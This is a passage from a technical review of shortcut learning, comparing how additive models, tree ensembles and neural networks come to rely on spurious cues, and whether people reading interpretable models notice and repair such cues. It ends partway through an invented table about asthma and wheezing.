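Boosting that cycles through the features in very small steps gives each a contribution of about 1. A penalty on squared contributions does the same, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A penalty on absolute size, which many sparse methods use, is equal for 1 + 1 and 2 + 0, so a feature that is slightly more precise than the other may receive the entire contribution of 2. When the grass feature reverses, a cow's score is 0 if the two contributions are equal, 2 if only the outline contributes and −2 if only the grass contributes.

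When the features sometimes disagree, as in the 800 photographs, boosting reaches the same weights after enough training, however it chooses which feature to update. But modellers usually stop boosting early. Greedy boosting, which always updates the feature that reduces the error most, raises the grass's weight from 0 to about 1.21 before it gives the outline any weight. If boosting updates the features in turn instead, the outline's weight starts at about seven ninths of the grass's.

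*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared such methods on ten data sets, including the pneumonia data and data on income, credit card fraud and reoffending. Each data set had between 457 and 284,807 examples. The four most accurate kinds of additive model had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their shape functions often differed substantially.

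Chang and colleagues studied sparsity by comparing the explainable boosting machine with a greedy version of it. On the reoffending data, the ordinary version showed clear effects of race and sex, while the greedy version showed almost none. Removing race from the ordinary version increased its loss by only 0.1 per cent, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether race should appear in the model. The researchers warn that a sparse model may look unbiased because correlated features, such as a postcode, carry the effect of race.

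Sparsity also affected some small groups more than others. On the income data, the greedy version's loss was 5 per cent higher than the ordinary version's overall, but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". On the reoffending data, it was 0.5 per cent higher overall, 6 per cent higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2 per cent lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Because these last two groups are so small and their results point in opposite directions, the income result is better evidence that sparsity increases loss more for small groups.

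These findings do not show that the ordinary version distributes credit correctly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the real causes. Taking the features in turn makes a cue more likely to appear in the charts, but it can also give the cue weight that could have gone to the core feature.

The shapes a model can fit also affect which cues it uses. In data on 24,508 intensive-care patients, missing values of a lung-function measure had been replaced with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement in healthier patients, so a value of 332 became a cue for low risk. Models built from trees learned a sharp drop in risk at that value. Splines, which build each curve from smooth pieces, could not represent the drop. They spread its effect over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose measured values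 fell in that range.

The tree-based models also showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these to more aggressive treatment above each threshold, which would be another case of treatment lowering the observed risk. But in their simulation, the tree-based models learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175 even though the labels were generated from a smooth curve. So a jump in the chart doesn't by itself show that doctors changed the treatment at that blood pressure.

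### Concurvity

When one feature's curve can be reproduced from the curves of the others, a problem called concurvity, an additive model can learn effects that cancel out on the training data. Suppose photographs taken from further away always show more grass, so that distance exactly determines the percentage of green. The model could add 3 to the log-odds for distant photographs through the distance curve and subtract 3 through the grass curve without changing its training predictions. On a farm where distant photographs show little grass, the two terms would no longer cancel, and the log-odds could be wrong by 3.

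*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) explains that concurvity arises easily in very flexible additive models because ordinary fitting does not constrain how the curves relate to one another. It proposes penalizing correlation between the features' contributions. Modellers have to balance this penalty against fit to the data, although the fit need not suffer if the features are independent.

The penalty would prevent large terms that cancel each other, but it would not identify the cue. If the outline and the grass always agree, their contributions can be uncorrelated only if one has no effect, and the penalty is equally low whichever it is.

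### Many equally accurate models

The choice among related features is easier to examine if you look at all the good models at once. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set that Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping contains every model f of a given kind for which

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε.

In the example with three body features, the model that uses only grass and the model that uses only body features both fall within a tolerance of four percentage points, although only the grass model fails on the reversed farms.

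The smallest tolerance at which the set includes a model without the cue is the training accuracy you would lose by avoiding the cue, here 3.8 points. If the cue and a core feature always agree in training, this loss is zero, so any reliance on the cue comes from how the learner breaks ties or divides weight between the two features. If every model in the set uses the cue even at a large tolerance, the cue carries information that the other features lack, and changing the search procedure will not help much.

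Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, gave the first method for listing all the nearly optimal sparse trees. A user can then check how much a feature matters across these trees instead of relying on one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) applies the idea to additive models.

The set can also include models of different kinds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a small decision tree that is right about 72 per cent of the time and a sparse additive model, with a score for each of 11 features, that performs about as well. A user can't tell from accuracy on the training distribution which of these models will work better after conditions change. To judge that, the user needs either knowledge about the features or data in which the cue's link with the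 label is different.

### Learning the structure from randomised data

Zeng and colleagues obtained such data from Bing, which shuffled the adverts and chose the page layout at random in a small share of searches. This broke the link between an advert's position and its relevance. Their method, the causal transfer random forest, chooses all its splits using the randomised data. It then estimates the probability of a click in each leaf from both the randomised data and the ordinary logs.

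The causal transfer forest differs from a standard forest trained on the pooled data mainly in which data determine the splits. Comparing the two can therefore test whether the cue enters the model through the choice of splits. If masking by position is an important problem, the causal transfer forest should do better than the standard forest after the page layout changes.

In a simulated auction, an advert's position did not affect whether users clicked, so position could help predict clicks but did not cause them. Forests that learned their splits from randomised data were less likely to rank position among the five most important features. The causal transfer forest also predicted better than the other forests as the rules for displaying adverts moved further from those in the logs.

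The differences were much smaller on real Bing traffic with radically changed pages. The bias in the table is the gap between predicted and actual average click rates, as a share of the actual rate.

| Forest | AUC | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs only | 0.9273 | 3.87% |
| Logs and randomised data pooled | 0.9282 | 3.39% |
| Causal transfer forest | 0.9285 | 2.90% |
| Trained on the changed pages | 0.9287 | 0.58% |

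Changing the source of the splits reduced the bias by about half a percentage point and hardly affected the AUC. This supports the diagnosis, but most of the bias remained, possibly because the leaves still use the ordinary logs. If position really affects clicks and a leaf mixes adverts from different positions, its click rate will partly reflect where the old system placed them.

The results don't show that trees relied on position more than was optimal for the logs. Position was informative there, and randomisation changed both the data and the tree the search produced. The method also requires features that someone can set at random, which excludes features such as whether a patient has asthma. Bing could shuffle its adverts, but the cost limited this to less than 1 per cent of traffic.

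## Whether neural networks take shortcuts more than other learners

Linear classifiers, trees and additive models can all give a cue more weight than the most accurate rule would, so excess reliance is not unique to neural networks, though networks may show more of it on the same data. Researchers disagree about this partly because some call any rule that fails outside the training conditions a shortcut, while others consider only reliance that an ideal learner would have avoided.

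### Two general claims and one about architecture

Geirhos and colleagues base their general claim on animals and students as well as machines. In one of their examples, rats in a maze seemed to tell subtle colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and could no longer do it once the experimenters controlled for smell. In another example, a student who has learned the textbook by rote does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who tried to understand the subject. The rat example comes from a personal communication and the students are invented, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show how common such behaviour is.

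Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts in machines to opportunities in the data and to the way a learner combines features. Training a classifier to separate classes rewards any feature that separates them, whether or not it is part of the object's definition. Larger data sets don't solve this, because they have systematic biases too. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data can't replace assumptions, and they call the assumptions built into a learner its inductive bias.

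These assumptions can rule out a particular shortcut. The network that sorted stars from moons by their location was fully connected, so every unit in one layer received input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which searches for the same patterns all over an image, would have prevented that shortcut. Their general claim therefore allows for large differences between learners.

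The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that observational data alone cannot settle what would happen under an intervention, whatever learner analyses them. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug, and 80 per cent of those who take it recover, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. The drug may raise everyone's chance of recovery from 60 to 80 per cent, or it may do nothing and the patients who took it were healthier to begin with. Giving it to everyone would produce a recovery rate of 80 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. The existing records would be the same in both cases, so a deep network trained on them has no better basis for choosing between the two explanations than a rule list with one rule.

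The pneumonia project faced this problem when it used deaths in hospital to estimate the risk at home. Pearl's argument sets a limit for every learner, but it doesn't show whether some learners rely on a cue more than others within that limit.

Hermann and colleagues call the propensity to learn shortcuts "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures". They subtract the optimal classifier's reliance on a shortcut before calling a model biased, so their claim covers only reliance beyond that level.

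### Two features on different scales

To measure the excess, Hermann and colleagues generated data with one core feature and one cue. Within each class, both features were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and had a correlation of 0.6. Each feature was centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so its sign gave the right label with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The core feature had a μ of 1.28, which made it right 90 per cent of the time, and the cue was never more reliable.

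They then spread the two features over 100 inputs:

x = α_core w_core z_core + α_cue w_cue z_cue

Here z is a feature's value, w is a random vector of length 1 in the input space, and α sets the feature's scale. They call a feature more "available" if a model can extract it more easily, and they made the cue more available by raising α_cue relative to α_core. Each training set had 3,200 examples, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

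If the cue is right 85 per cent of the time, the optimal classifier is

log-odds = 2.06 × core + 0.84 × cue

and it is right 90.7 per cent of the time, barely more often than the core feature alone. Changing α does not alter this rule, because a change of units neither adds nor removes information.

Feature scale did affect the neural networks. The standard network in the experiments had eight layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. When the two features were equally predictive, the network relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the cue's scale was large enough relative to the core feature's, the network relied more on the cue even if it was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the bias was 0.53. For comparison, reliance itself ranges from −1 for a model that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the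 cue.

When the cue's scale was 64 times that of the core feature, bias increased with the number of layers. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped function) was enough to produce bias, while the same network with linear units was relatively unbiased. This comparison is well controlled because the networks differed only in the function their units applied.

The result for linear models applies to a narrow setting, though. Hermann and colleagues used a squared-error loss, describe no penalty on the weights, and had two classes that overlap. When there is no penalty and only one linear rule fits best, a larger scale does not make a linear classifier favour a feature. The best possible rule for these data is also linear, so the linear networks could represent it.

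Hermann and colleagues did not test trees, and the result would have depended on how they presented the data. When the cue has 64 times the scale of the core feature, it accounts for nearly all the variation in a typical input column. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it could hardly detect the core feature, whereas a linear model can recover it by subtracting one column from another. But if each feature had its own column, scale would not affect the tree.

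### Backgrounds and birds

The same researchers also drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, relied too much on the cue when its shape covered more of the image, even when the cue was less predictive. They suggest this may be why networks often use the background of a photograph, which usually fills more of the image than the object does.

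They then trained the network on Waterbirds images in which the type of bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time. As they strengthened the link between background and label, accuracy on images with a mismatched background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or converting the background to grey raised accuracy on the mismatched images.

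This result is harder to interpret as excess reliance than the results with generated numbers. The optimal classifier is given the type of bird, but the network had to learn to recognise it from about 1,200 photographs. If the network recognised birds poorly, the background was comparatively informative, and a learner making the best use of so few images might have relied on it too. Hermann and colleagues also report that pretraining on a large image collection helped, though the pretrained network was still sensitive to changes in the background. More data may therefore remove part of the problem.

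### What the kernel theorem explains

Hermann and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about very wide networks. Training such a network resembles regression with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The fitted prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions.

For linear units, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. If each class is tightly clustered around its average, this kernel has only one relevant eigenfunction, which is linear. Enlarging a feature can then stretch the prediction function but not change its shape.

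For ReLU units they approximate the kernel by

k(x, z) = a‖x‖‖z‖(1 + cos θ)²

where θ is the angle between the inputs x and z, ‖x‖ is the length of x and a is a constant. This kernel has two relevant eigenfunctions, one linear and one curved, so enlarging a feature can change how much each contributes. To measure the change, the researchers compute the alignment between the original prediction function and the one after rescaling, which is 1 if the two have the same shape. They then compare how the alignment responds to the scale of each feature.

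The first eight derivatives of the alignment are equally large for both features. The ninth derivatives differ in size by

5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

where a₁ and a₂ are now the scales of the two features. Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of a and μ. A feature can therefore make up for lower predictivity with a larger scale. If the core feature is right 90 per cent of the time and the cue 85 per cent, the cue needs only 1.24 times the scale to become the feature to which the network is more sensitive.

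The theorem explains the direction of the bias but not its size. If two features are equally strong and the scale of one doubles, the alignment under the approximate kernel falls from 1 to about 0.9999998. Even an unlimited increase lowers it only to about 0.9996. The large biases in the experiments must have come mostly from something the theorem leaves out, such as extra layers, overlap between the classes or changes in the network's internal features during training.

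The theorem also isn't specific to neural networks. A regression with this kernel would have the same sensitivity to scale without requiring a network. The SVM that learned to recognise newsgroup headers used a different kind of nonlinear kernel.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

A cue can be easy to learn because of its scale or because it needs only a simple decision boundary. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. Their simplest feature is above 0.1 for one class and below −0.1 for the other. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

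In one data set, one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features all predicted the label perfectly. The researchers tested which of them a trained network used by randomising a feature's values so that they no longer matched the labels. Randomising the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the others together had no effect. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and it persisted with 249 complex features.

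The result was similar for images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

Each of these features was enough on its own for perfect accuracy on ordinary data. A decision tree with each feature in its own column would also rely on just one, splitting once on the simple feature and stopping. These experiments show which feature networks choose when several predict equally well, but they don't show that networks are unusual in relying on one.

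In another experiment, using only the simplest feature did reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues combined a noisy simple feature, which predicted the label correctly only 95 per cent of the time, with seven-band features that always predicted it correctly, so the optimal weight on the noisy feature was zero. They trained networks of six sizes, with many training settings for each. The networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on test data, and randomising the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to chance. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions without learning the bands.

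When the researchers removed the noisy feature, networks of the same sizes reached 100 per cent with the same number of examples. The networks therefore had enough data and capacity to learn the complex features, but they didn't learn them when an easier feature was available. This is the clearest evidence that the usual way of training networks can make them rely more on a cue. Unlike most of the shortcuts described so far, this one would also lower the score on an ordinary test set, although a user who saw 95 per cent might not realise that 100 was possible.

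Shah and colleagues tested only neural networks. Logistic regression can't make good use of alternating bands, so it would also depend on the noisy feature. A greedy tree might do better. It could isolate the ambiguous tenth of the examples with two cuts on the noisy feature, then split that tenth on a banded feature until each part held a single class. This would require each feature to have its own column, but the researchers randomly rotated their data, which mixes the features in every column.

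### A cue that delays learning

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* explains how an easy cue can interfere with a harder feature. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. LaBonte and Muthukumar use inputs that are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither of these two inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is a cue that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

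One analysis covers a network with two layers of weights, trained in small steps on fresh batches of examples. At first, the weights on the cue and on the XOR signal both grow geometrically. Each step also adds a fixed amount to both, and with d inputs this amount is about √d times larger for the cue. Once the cue gives most examples a large margin, those examples have little effect on training, so the weights on the XOR signal almost stop growing.

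The theorem applies when the minority share λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/ln d as the number of inputs d grows. The network then gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong, even at a point in training when it would have learned XOR without the cue.

With a fixed minority share, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network did learn XOR when the minority was large enough, although some of its units went on using the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified calculation for a single unit, in which the XOR signal overtakes the cue at time

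τ = ln(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where s is the starting strength of the XOR signal and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If s is 0.01, the signal overtakes the cue at about 13 when the minority makes up 10 per cent of the data, at 59 when it makes up 1 per cent, and at 404 when it makes up 0.1 per cent. The cue delays learning in this calculation but does not prevent it.

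Until then, the cue's contribution settles at γ, the best weight for a model that uses only the cue. The network relies on the cue too much only when compared with a rule that includes XOR, which the network has not yet learned.

A linear model cannot represent the XOR signal. Logistic regression on these data gives the first two inputs no weight and the cue a weight of γ, so it gets every minority example wrong however long it trains. None of its reliance on the cue is excess relative to the best linear rule, but all of it is excess relative to the most accurate rule of any kind, which ignores the cue.

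Some other readable models would also have difficulty learning XOR. An additive model can represent it only if it includes feature pairs. A greedy tree splits on the cue first and may stop there, because neither XOR input reduces the entropy alone. A rule list can express XOR with two rules if each may test two inputs, but it needs only one rule to use the cue. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the XOR list scores 0.02 and the cue list scores 0.01 plus the minority share, so the search chooses the cue whenever the minority makes up less than 1 per cent of the examples.

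### A horse classifier that read the copyright tag

Evidence on the other side comes from image classifiers used before deep networks became dominant. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. A Fisher vector summarises the statistics of many small image patches, and an SVM classifies the summary. To see which parts of a photograph mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to individual pixels and displays the result as a heat map.

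The Fisher vector classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) revisited the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* and compared the classifier's heat maps with those of a deep network. The network's most relevant pixels were on the horse and its rider, so in this case the older method took a shortcut that the network avoided.

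The comparison confounds architecture with pretraining, because the network had already learned from a much larger set of images before the researchers fine-tuned it. It therefore started with features that could distinguish horses from other objects, so the tag was less useful to it. The Fisher vector classifier used a cruder description of the animal, and the optimal reliance on a cue increases when the core feature is weak. Nobody calculated how much the most accurate rule for these photographs would have used the tag, so the case can't show that the classifier relied on it excessively.

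The comparison with the Fisher vector classifier shows that a network can rely less on a cue than a simpler model trained for the same task. If the network had relied on the cue more, people might well have cited the comparison as evidence that deep learning is prone to shortcuts.

### Tree ensembles on tables

People who work with tabular data usually choose between neural networks and tree ensembles. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight data sets covering topics such as income, diabetes, reoffending and credit. They trained more than 340,000 versions in all. For each data set, they divided people into four groups by two attributes, often race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

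Random forests and boosted trees matched or beat neural networks trained with methods designed to protect the worst-served groups. These methods change the loss so that training concentrates on the examples or groups with the largest errors. On three of the four largest data sets, XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, was significantly more accurate than two of these methods, both overall and in the worst-served group, even though its training gave no group special treatment.

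Accuracy by group does not measure a model's use of cues. The groups are defined by sex and race, not by whether a cue points to the wrong label. A cue that works equally well for men and women of every race would raise accuracy in all four groups and still fail when conditions change. The test data also came from the same source as the training data, so the cues kept their links with the labels.

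Gardner and colleagues did not identify why the trees did well. They think it is probably because tree ensembles predict well on tabular data in general, since overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst group were strongly correlated (median correlation 0.87). They also suggest that trees may suit the differences between groups in tabular data, or that averaging many trees may help.

Networks have since become more competitive. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the developers of the TabPFN models, claims that tabular foundation models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance that takes a user's whole training table as input and makes its predictions in a single pass, without further training.

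*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 data sets, first clean and then deliberately corrupted in eight ways. TabPFN had the higher average score on clean data (0.854 against 0.828) and under every kind of corruption, although for one kind the difference could have been due to chance. But TabPFN's score fell more than XGBoost's under five of the eight corruptions, mostly by small amounts, so its lead comes more from its higher score on clean data than from greater resistance to corruption.

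These corruptions don't show how much either model would rely on a planted cue. The statistical study *TabPFN* (2025) found that the network sometimes outperformed specialised methods under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the label stays the same. That result doesn't show how much the network would rely on a planted cue either, because the relation between inputs and label changes when a cue becomes misleading.

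Tabular foundation models would be a useful test of the claim about deep nonlinear architectures. Hermann and colleagues studied networks that adjust their weights while training on data that contain the cue, whereas TabPFN's weights are already fixed when it receives the table. The 2025 study describes TabPFN's predictions as approximate Bayesian inference, which averages over many possible explanations of the data. If the approximation is good and the averaging weights each explanation suitably, the model's reliance on a cue should be close to optimal even though it is a deep network.

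### Where the disagreement remains

Distinguishing optimal from excess reliance on a cue resolves much of the dispute. Geirhos and colleagues are right that other learners will also use a cue that adds information beyond the core features, and Hermann and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Such cases, including the coloured digits, can't show whether networks are more prone to excess reliance.

The remaining disagreement is about cues that a perfect learner would use less or not at all. The experiments with generated data partly support Hermann and colleagues, because networks relied on features with a large scale or a simple boundary much more than their predictive value justified. The noisy-feature experiment by Shah and colleagues is especially hard to explain otherwise, because the same networks could learn the better features when the cue was removed.

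Trees and penalised linear models, like neural networks, favour some cues over others, so which learner is most prone to shortcuts depends on the cue. A tree may be more likely than a network to rely on a hospital code with hundreds of values, but less likely to rely on a background that fills most of a photograph. Photographs and text contain many cues like that background, and networks are now the usual choice for both, which may be partly why reports of shortcuts so often involve networks.

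None of these studies directly measured the difference between neural networks and other learners on ordinary tables. Tanaka and colleagues came closest by testing a network and two kinds of tree ensemble on the same features, but they could not calculate how much an optimal classifier would rely on the cue. A direct test would generate tables from a known distribution, give every learner the same columns, and separately vary the cue's scale, its number of values and the complexity of the core feature. Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance on the cue from each learner's, as Hermann and colleagues did, would then show how much each learner over-relied on it.

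## Whether people notice and repair shortcuts in models they can read

No learner avoids every shortcut, so the people who build or use a model still have to find the ones it has learned. Caruana and colleagues argue that this is much easier when the model is readable. The pneumonia project's logistic regression had a visible negative weight on asthma, which anyone could correct by changing one number. In their additive model, the same correction means flattening or redrawing one chart.

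The alternative is to keep a complex model and explain its predictions afterwards. Kaur, Nori and colleagues report in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes this for high-stakes decisions because the explanation may not represent the model faithfully. For example, the tree extracted from the random forest that detected Heartbleed attacks matched the forest's decisions on the original data but did not capture what the forest depended on.

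The case for readable models depends on two uncertain assumptions: that a reader will notice a wrong term, and that changing the term will make the model safer.

### Apartment prices with visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others only its predictions. The researchers matched the models' predictions as closely as they could, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

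The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked for ordinary apartments, but the model badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The weight resembles a shortcut because extra bathrooms normally come with other things that buyers pay for.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, with an average error of $132,000, compared with more than $200,000 in the other groups. But people who could see a model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

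The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment might be an outlier. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million when the weights were visible and $1.32 million when they were hidden. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd apartment because the weights gave them too much to look at. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure attention directly.

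These participants were laypeople working through a list of apartments. Nobody asked them to look for a faulty weight, and they could not have changed one. The researchers, however, saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they invented apartments that would expose the problem. Visible weights may therefore help people audit a model, even if they distract those using it.

### Data scientists and planted problems

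Kaur and colleagues studied 11 data scientists whose jobs at a large technology company included checking models. Each received a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an explainable boosting machine with its charts, and the other five had boosted trees with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked the participants about the affected features.

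| Planted problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The first problem makes the age of 38 a cue for high income, so the chart shows a spike in predicted income at 38 and the model would overestimate the income of real 38-year-olds. One participant with the additive model saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The scoring was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

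In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Only 1.9 per cent could accurately explain the score axis on the single-feature charts, which shows the feature's contribution to the log-odds in an additive model.

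The additive model had advantages. People read its charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort, and they were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. Participants with more experience of machine learning were also less willing to deploy. But none of this work tested experts in the data's subject, whereas the people who questioned the asthma rule knew about pneumonia. A data scientist has less reason to know how income should vary with age than a doctor has to know that asthma is dangerous.

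Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, got a more encouraging result with a logistic regression they had deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the training photographs so that only the wolves had snow behind them. After people saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, more of them named snow as the likely cue and fewer trusted the classifier. This was an easy test, with one large cue that anyone could recognise once it was highlighted. A logistic regression's weights are readable only if its inputs are, and this classifier's inputs were the internal features of a neural network, so seeing its weights would not have helped.

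### Which shortcuts a reader can see

People noticed the asthma term because of its sign rather than its size. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to pneumonia records from a 1989 database, probably covering the same patients as the original project. In these models, a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20 per cent (a weight of about −0.22), chronic lung disease by 18 per cent and a history of chest pain by more than 30 per cent. Chest pain had the largest effect of the three but attracted no attention in the 1990s.

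When treatment only partly cancels a danger, a model can give that danger a weight that is too small but still has the expected sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia patients with a heart condition have a 30 per cent risk of death at home, compared with 12 per cent for other patients. In hospital, extra care reduces their risk to 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the others. A logistic regression fitted to the hospital records would give the condition a weight of +0.36, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the weight for risk at home, which is +1.15. A reader who checks that dangerous conditions have positive weights would approve the weight of +0.36.

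Many other cues in the evidence would also pass this kind of check. A positive weight on antibiotics in a sepsis model looks medically sensible, because patients with sepsis need antibiotics. The time-to-live field in network traffic looks like a technical detail, and only someone who knew how the test network was built would suspect it.

Related features can split a cue so that no single term looks important. The two education columns in the census data were a simple example, which only three of the eleven data scientists noticed. If a hundred terms each add 0.02 to the log-odds, together they multiply the odds by more than seven, though none would appear near the top of a list sorted by size. When related curves cancel each other out (concurvity), the charts instead show large effects that have little influence on the training predictions.

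Shortcuts are also harder to find in large models. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough to read in an afternoon. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues also studied has 4,456. Rather than go through them all, they looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. This explains individual predictions well, but it could easily miss a term that wrongly lowers the risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model, because it covers only the terms that raise the risk most.

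### Discovery by reading the curves

Lengerich and colleagues treat unexpected shapes in the curves as possible effects of medical decisions. The underlying risk should change smoothly as a blood value gets worse. If doctors start treating at a fixed threshold, the recorded risk may drop suddenly there. If they follow the threshold loosely, the risk may rise to a peak and then fall, because the sickest patients get treatment that moderately sick patients don't.

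They automated the search for both patterns. To find jumps, their program compares how well the model fits the outcomes with the jump and with a straight line through the same region. To find reversals, it looks for points where a curve switches between rising and falling.

They applied the method to three sets of intensive-care records collected at one hospital over several decades. In all three, the risk of death rose as blood sodium increased above the healthy range, then fell from about 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, a level much closer to normal. In the newest records, the risk associated with creatinine, a waste product used to measure kidney function, peaked at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre and fell at higher levels.

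The newest records also included treatments, so the researchers could check their explanation. The fall in risk at high sodium coincided with greater use of water and electrolytes, and the fall at high creatinine coincided with greater use of continuous dialysis. This is stronger evidence than any published for the asthma rule, but these associations may not be causal. For example, doctors may start dialysis only in patients they expect to survive.

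Some surprises also have several plausible explanations. In the 2015 pneumonia model, the risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement, which changes activity and health insurance. They suggested that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an artefact of the model, and proposed checking it on other samples. Such a check is sensible because readers can invent an explanation for almost any curve, as the data scientists did for the spike at 38. Chang and colleagues showed that additive models built from trees can produce jumps when the true curve is smooth.

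One way to check a model is to compare it with others that fit the data almost equally well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* examines a sudden dip near 330 in the curve for a measure of lung function in intensive-care patients. Of 10,000 such models sampled, 7,012 had the dip, but some of the others had an upward jump in the same place. Only about 0.012 per cent of the data fell in that part of the curve, so its shape hardly affected the fit and is a poor basis for a medical explanation.

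The automatic tests detect unexpected jumps or reversals in a feature's chart. A yes-or-no feature such as asthma has only two values, so its chart can't contain either. To notice an error there, someone has to know which way the effect should go.

A language model could supply some of that knowledge. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which a language model could only query prediction models and see their outputs. The language model found planted flaws in 23 of 24 flawed models, with the same result in all three blinded runs on each model. A script written for the purpose also found nearly every flaw, so the task may not have required medical knowledge.

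The language model was much worse at finding unexpected relationships that were real. About one in nine of those it suggested held up in later patients, twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs of features but lower than for the strongest candidates from a regression analysis. Its descriptions of the models were faithful but had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for an analyst's, so a doctor would still have a lot to read. Checking whether relationships hold in later patients doesn't identify shortcuts, because the asthma effect would probably hold in them too.

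### Repairing the asthma term

Someone who decides that the asthma term in a readable model is wrong can set it to zero or redraw it, according to Caruana and colleagues. For the neural networks, they mention removing the asthma feature, retraining without asthmatic patients, or relabelling asthmatics as if they had died. An invented example that includes wheezing shows how the side effects differ. Wheezing is also in the pneumonia records and is much more common in people with asthma.

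| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,000 | 800 | 10.0% |
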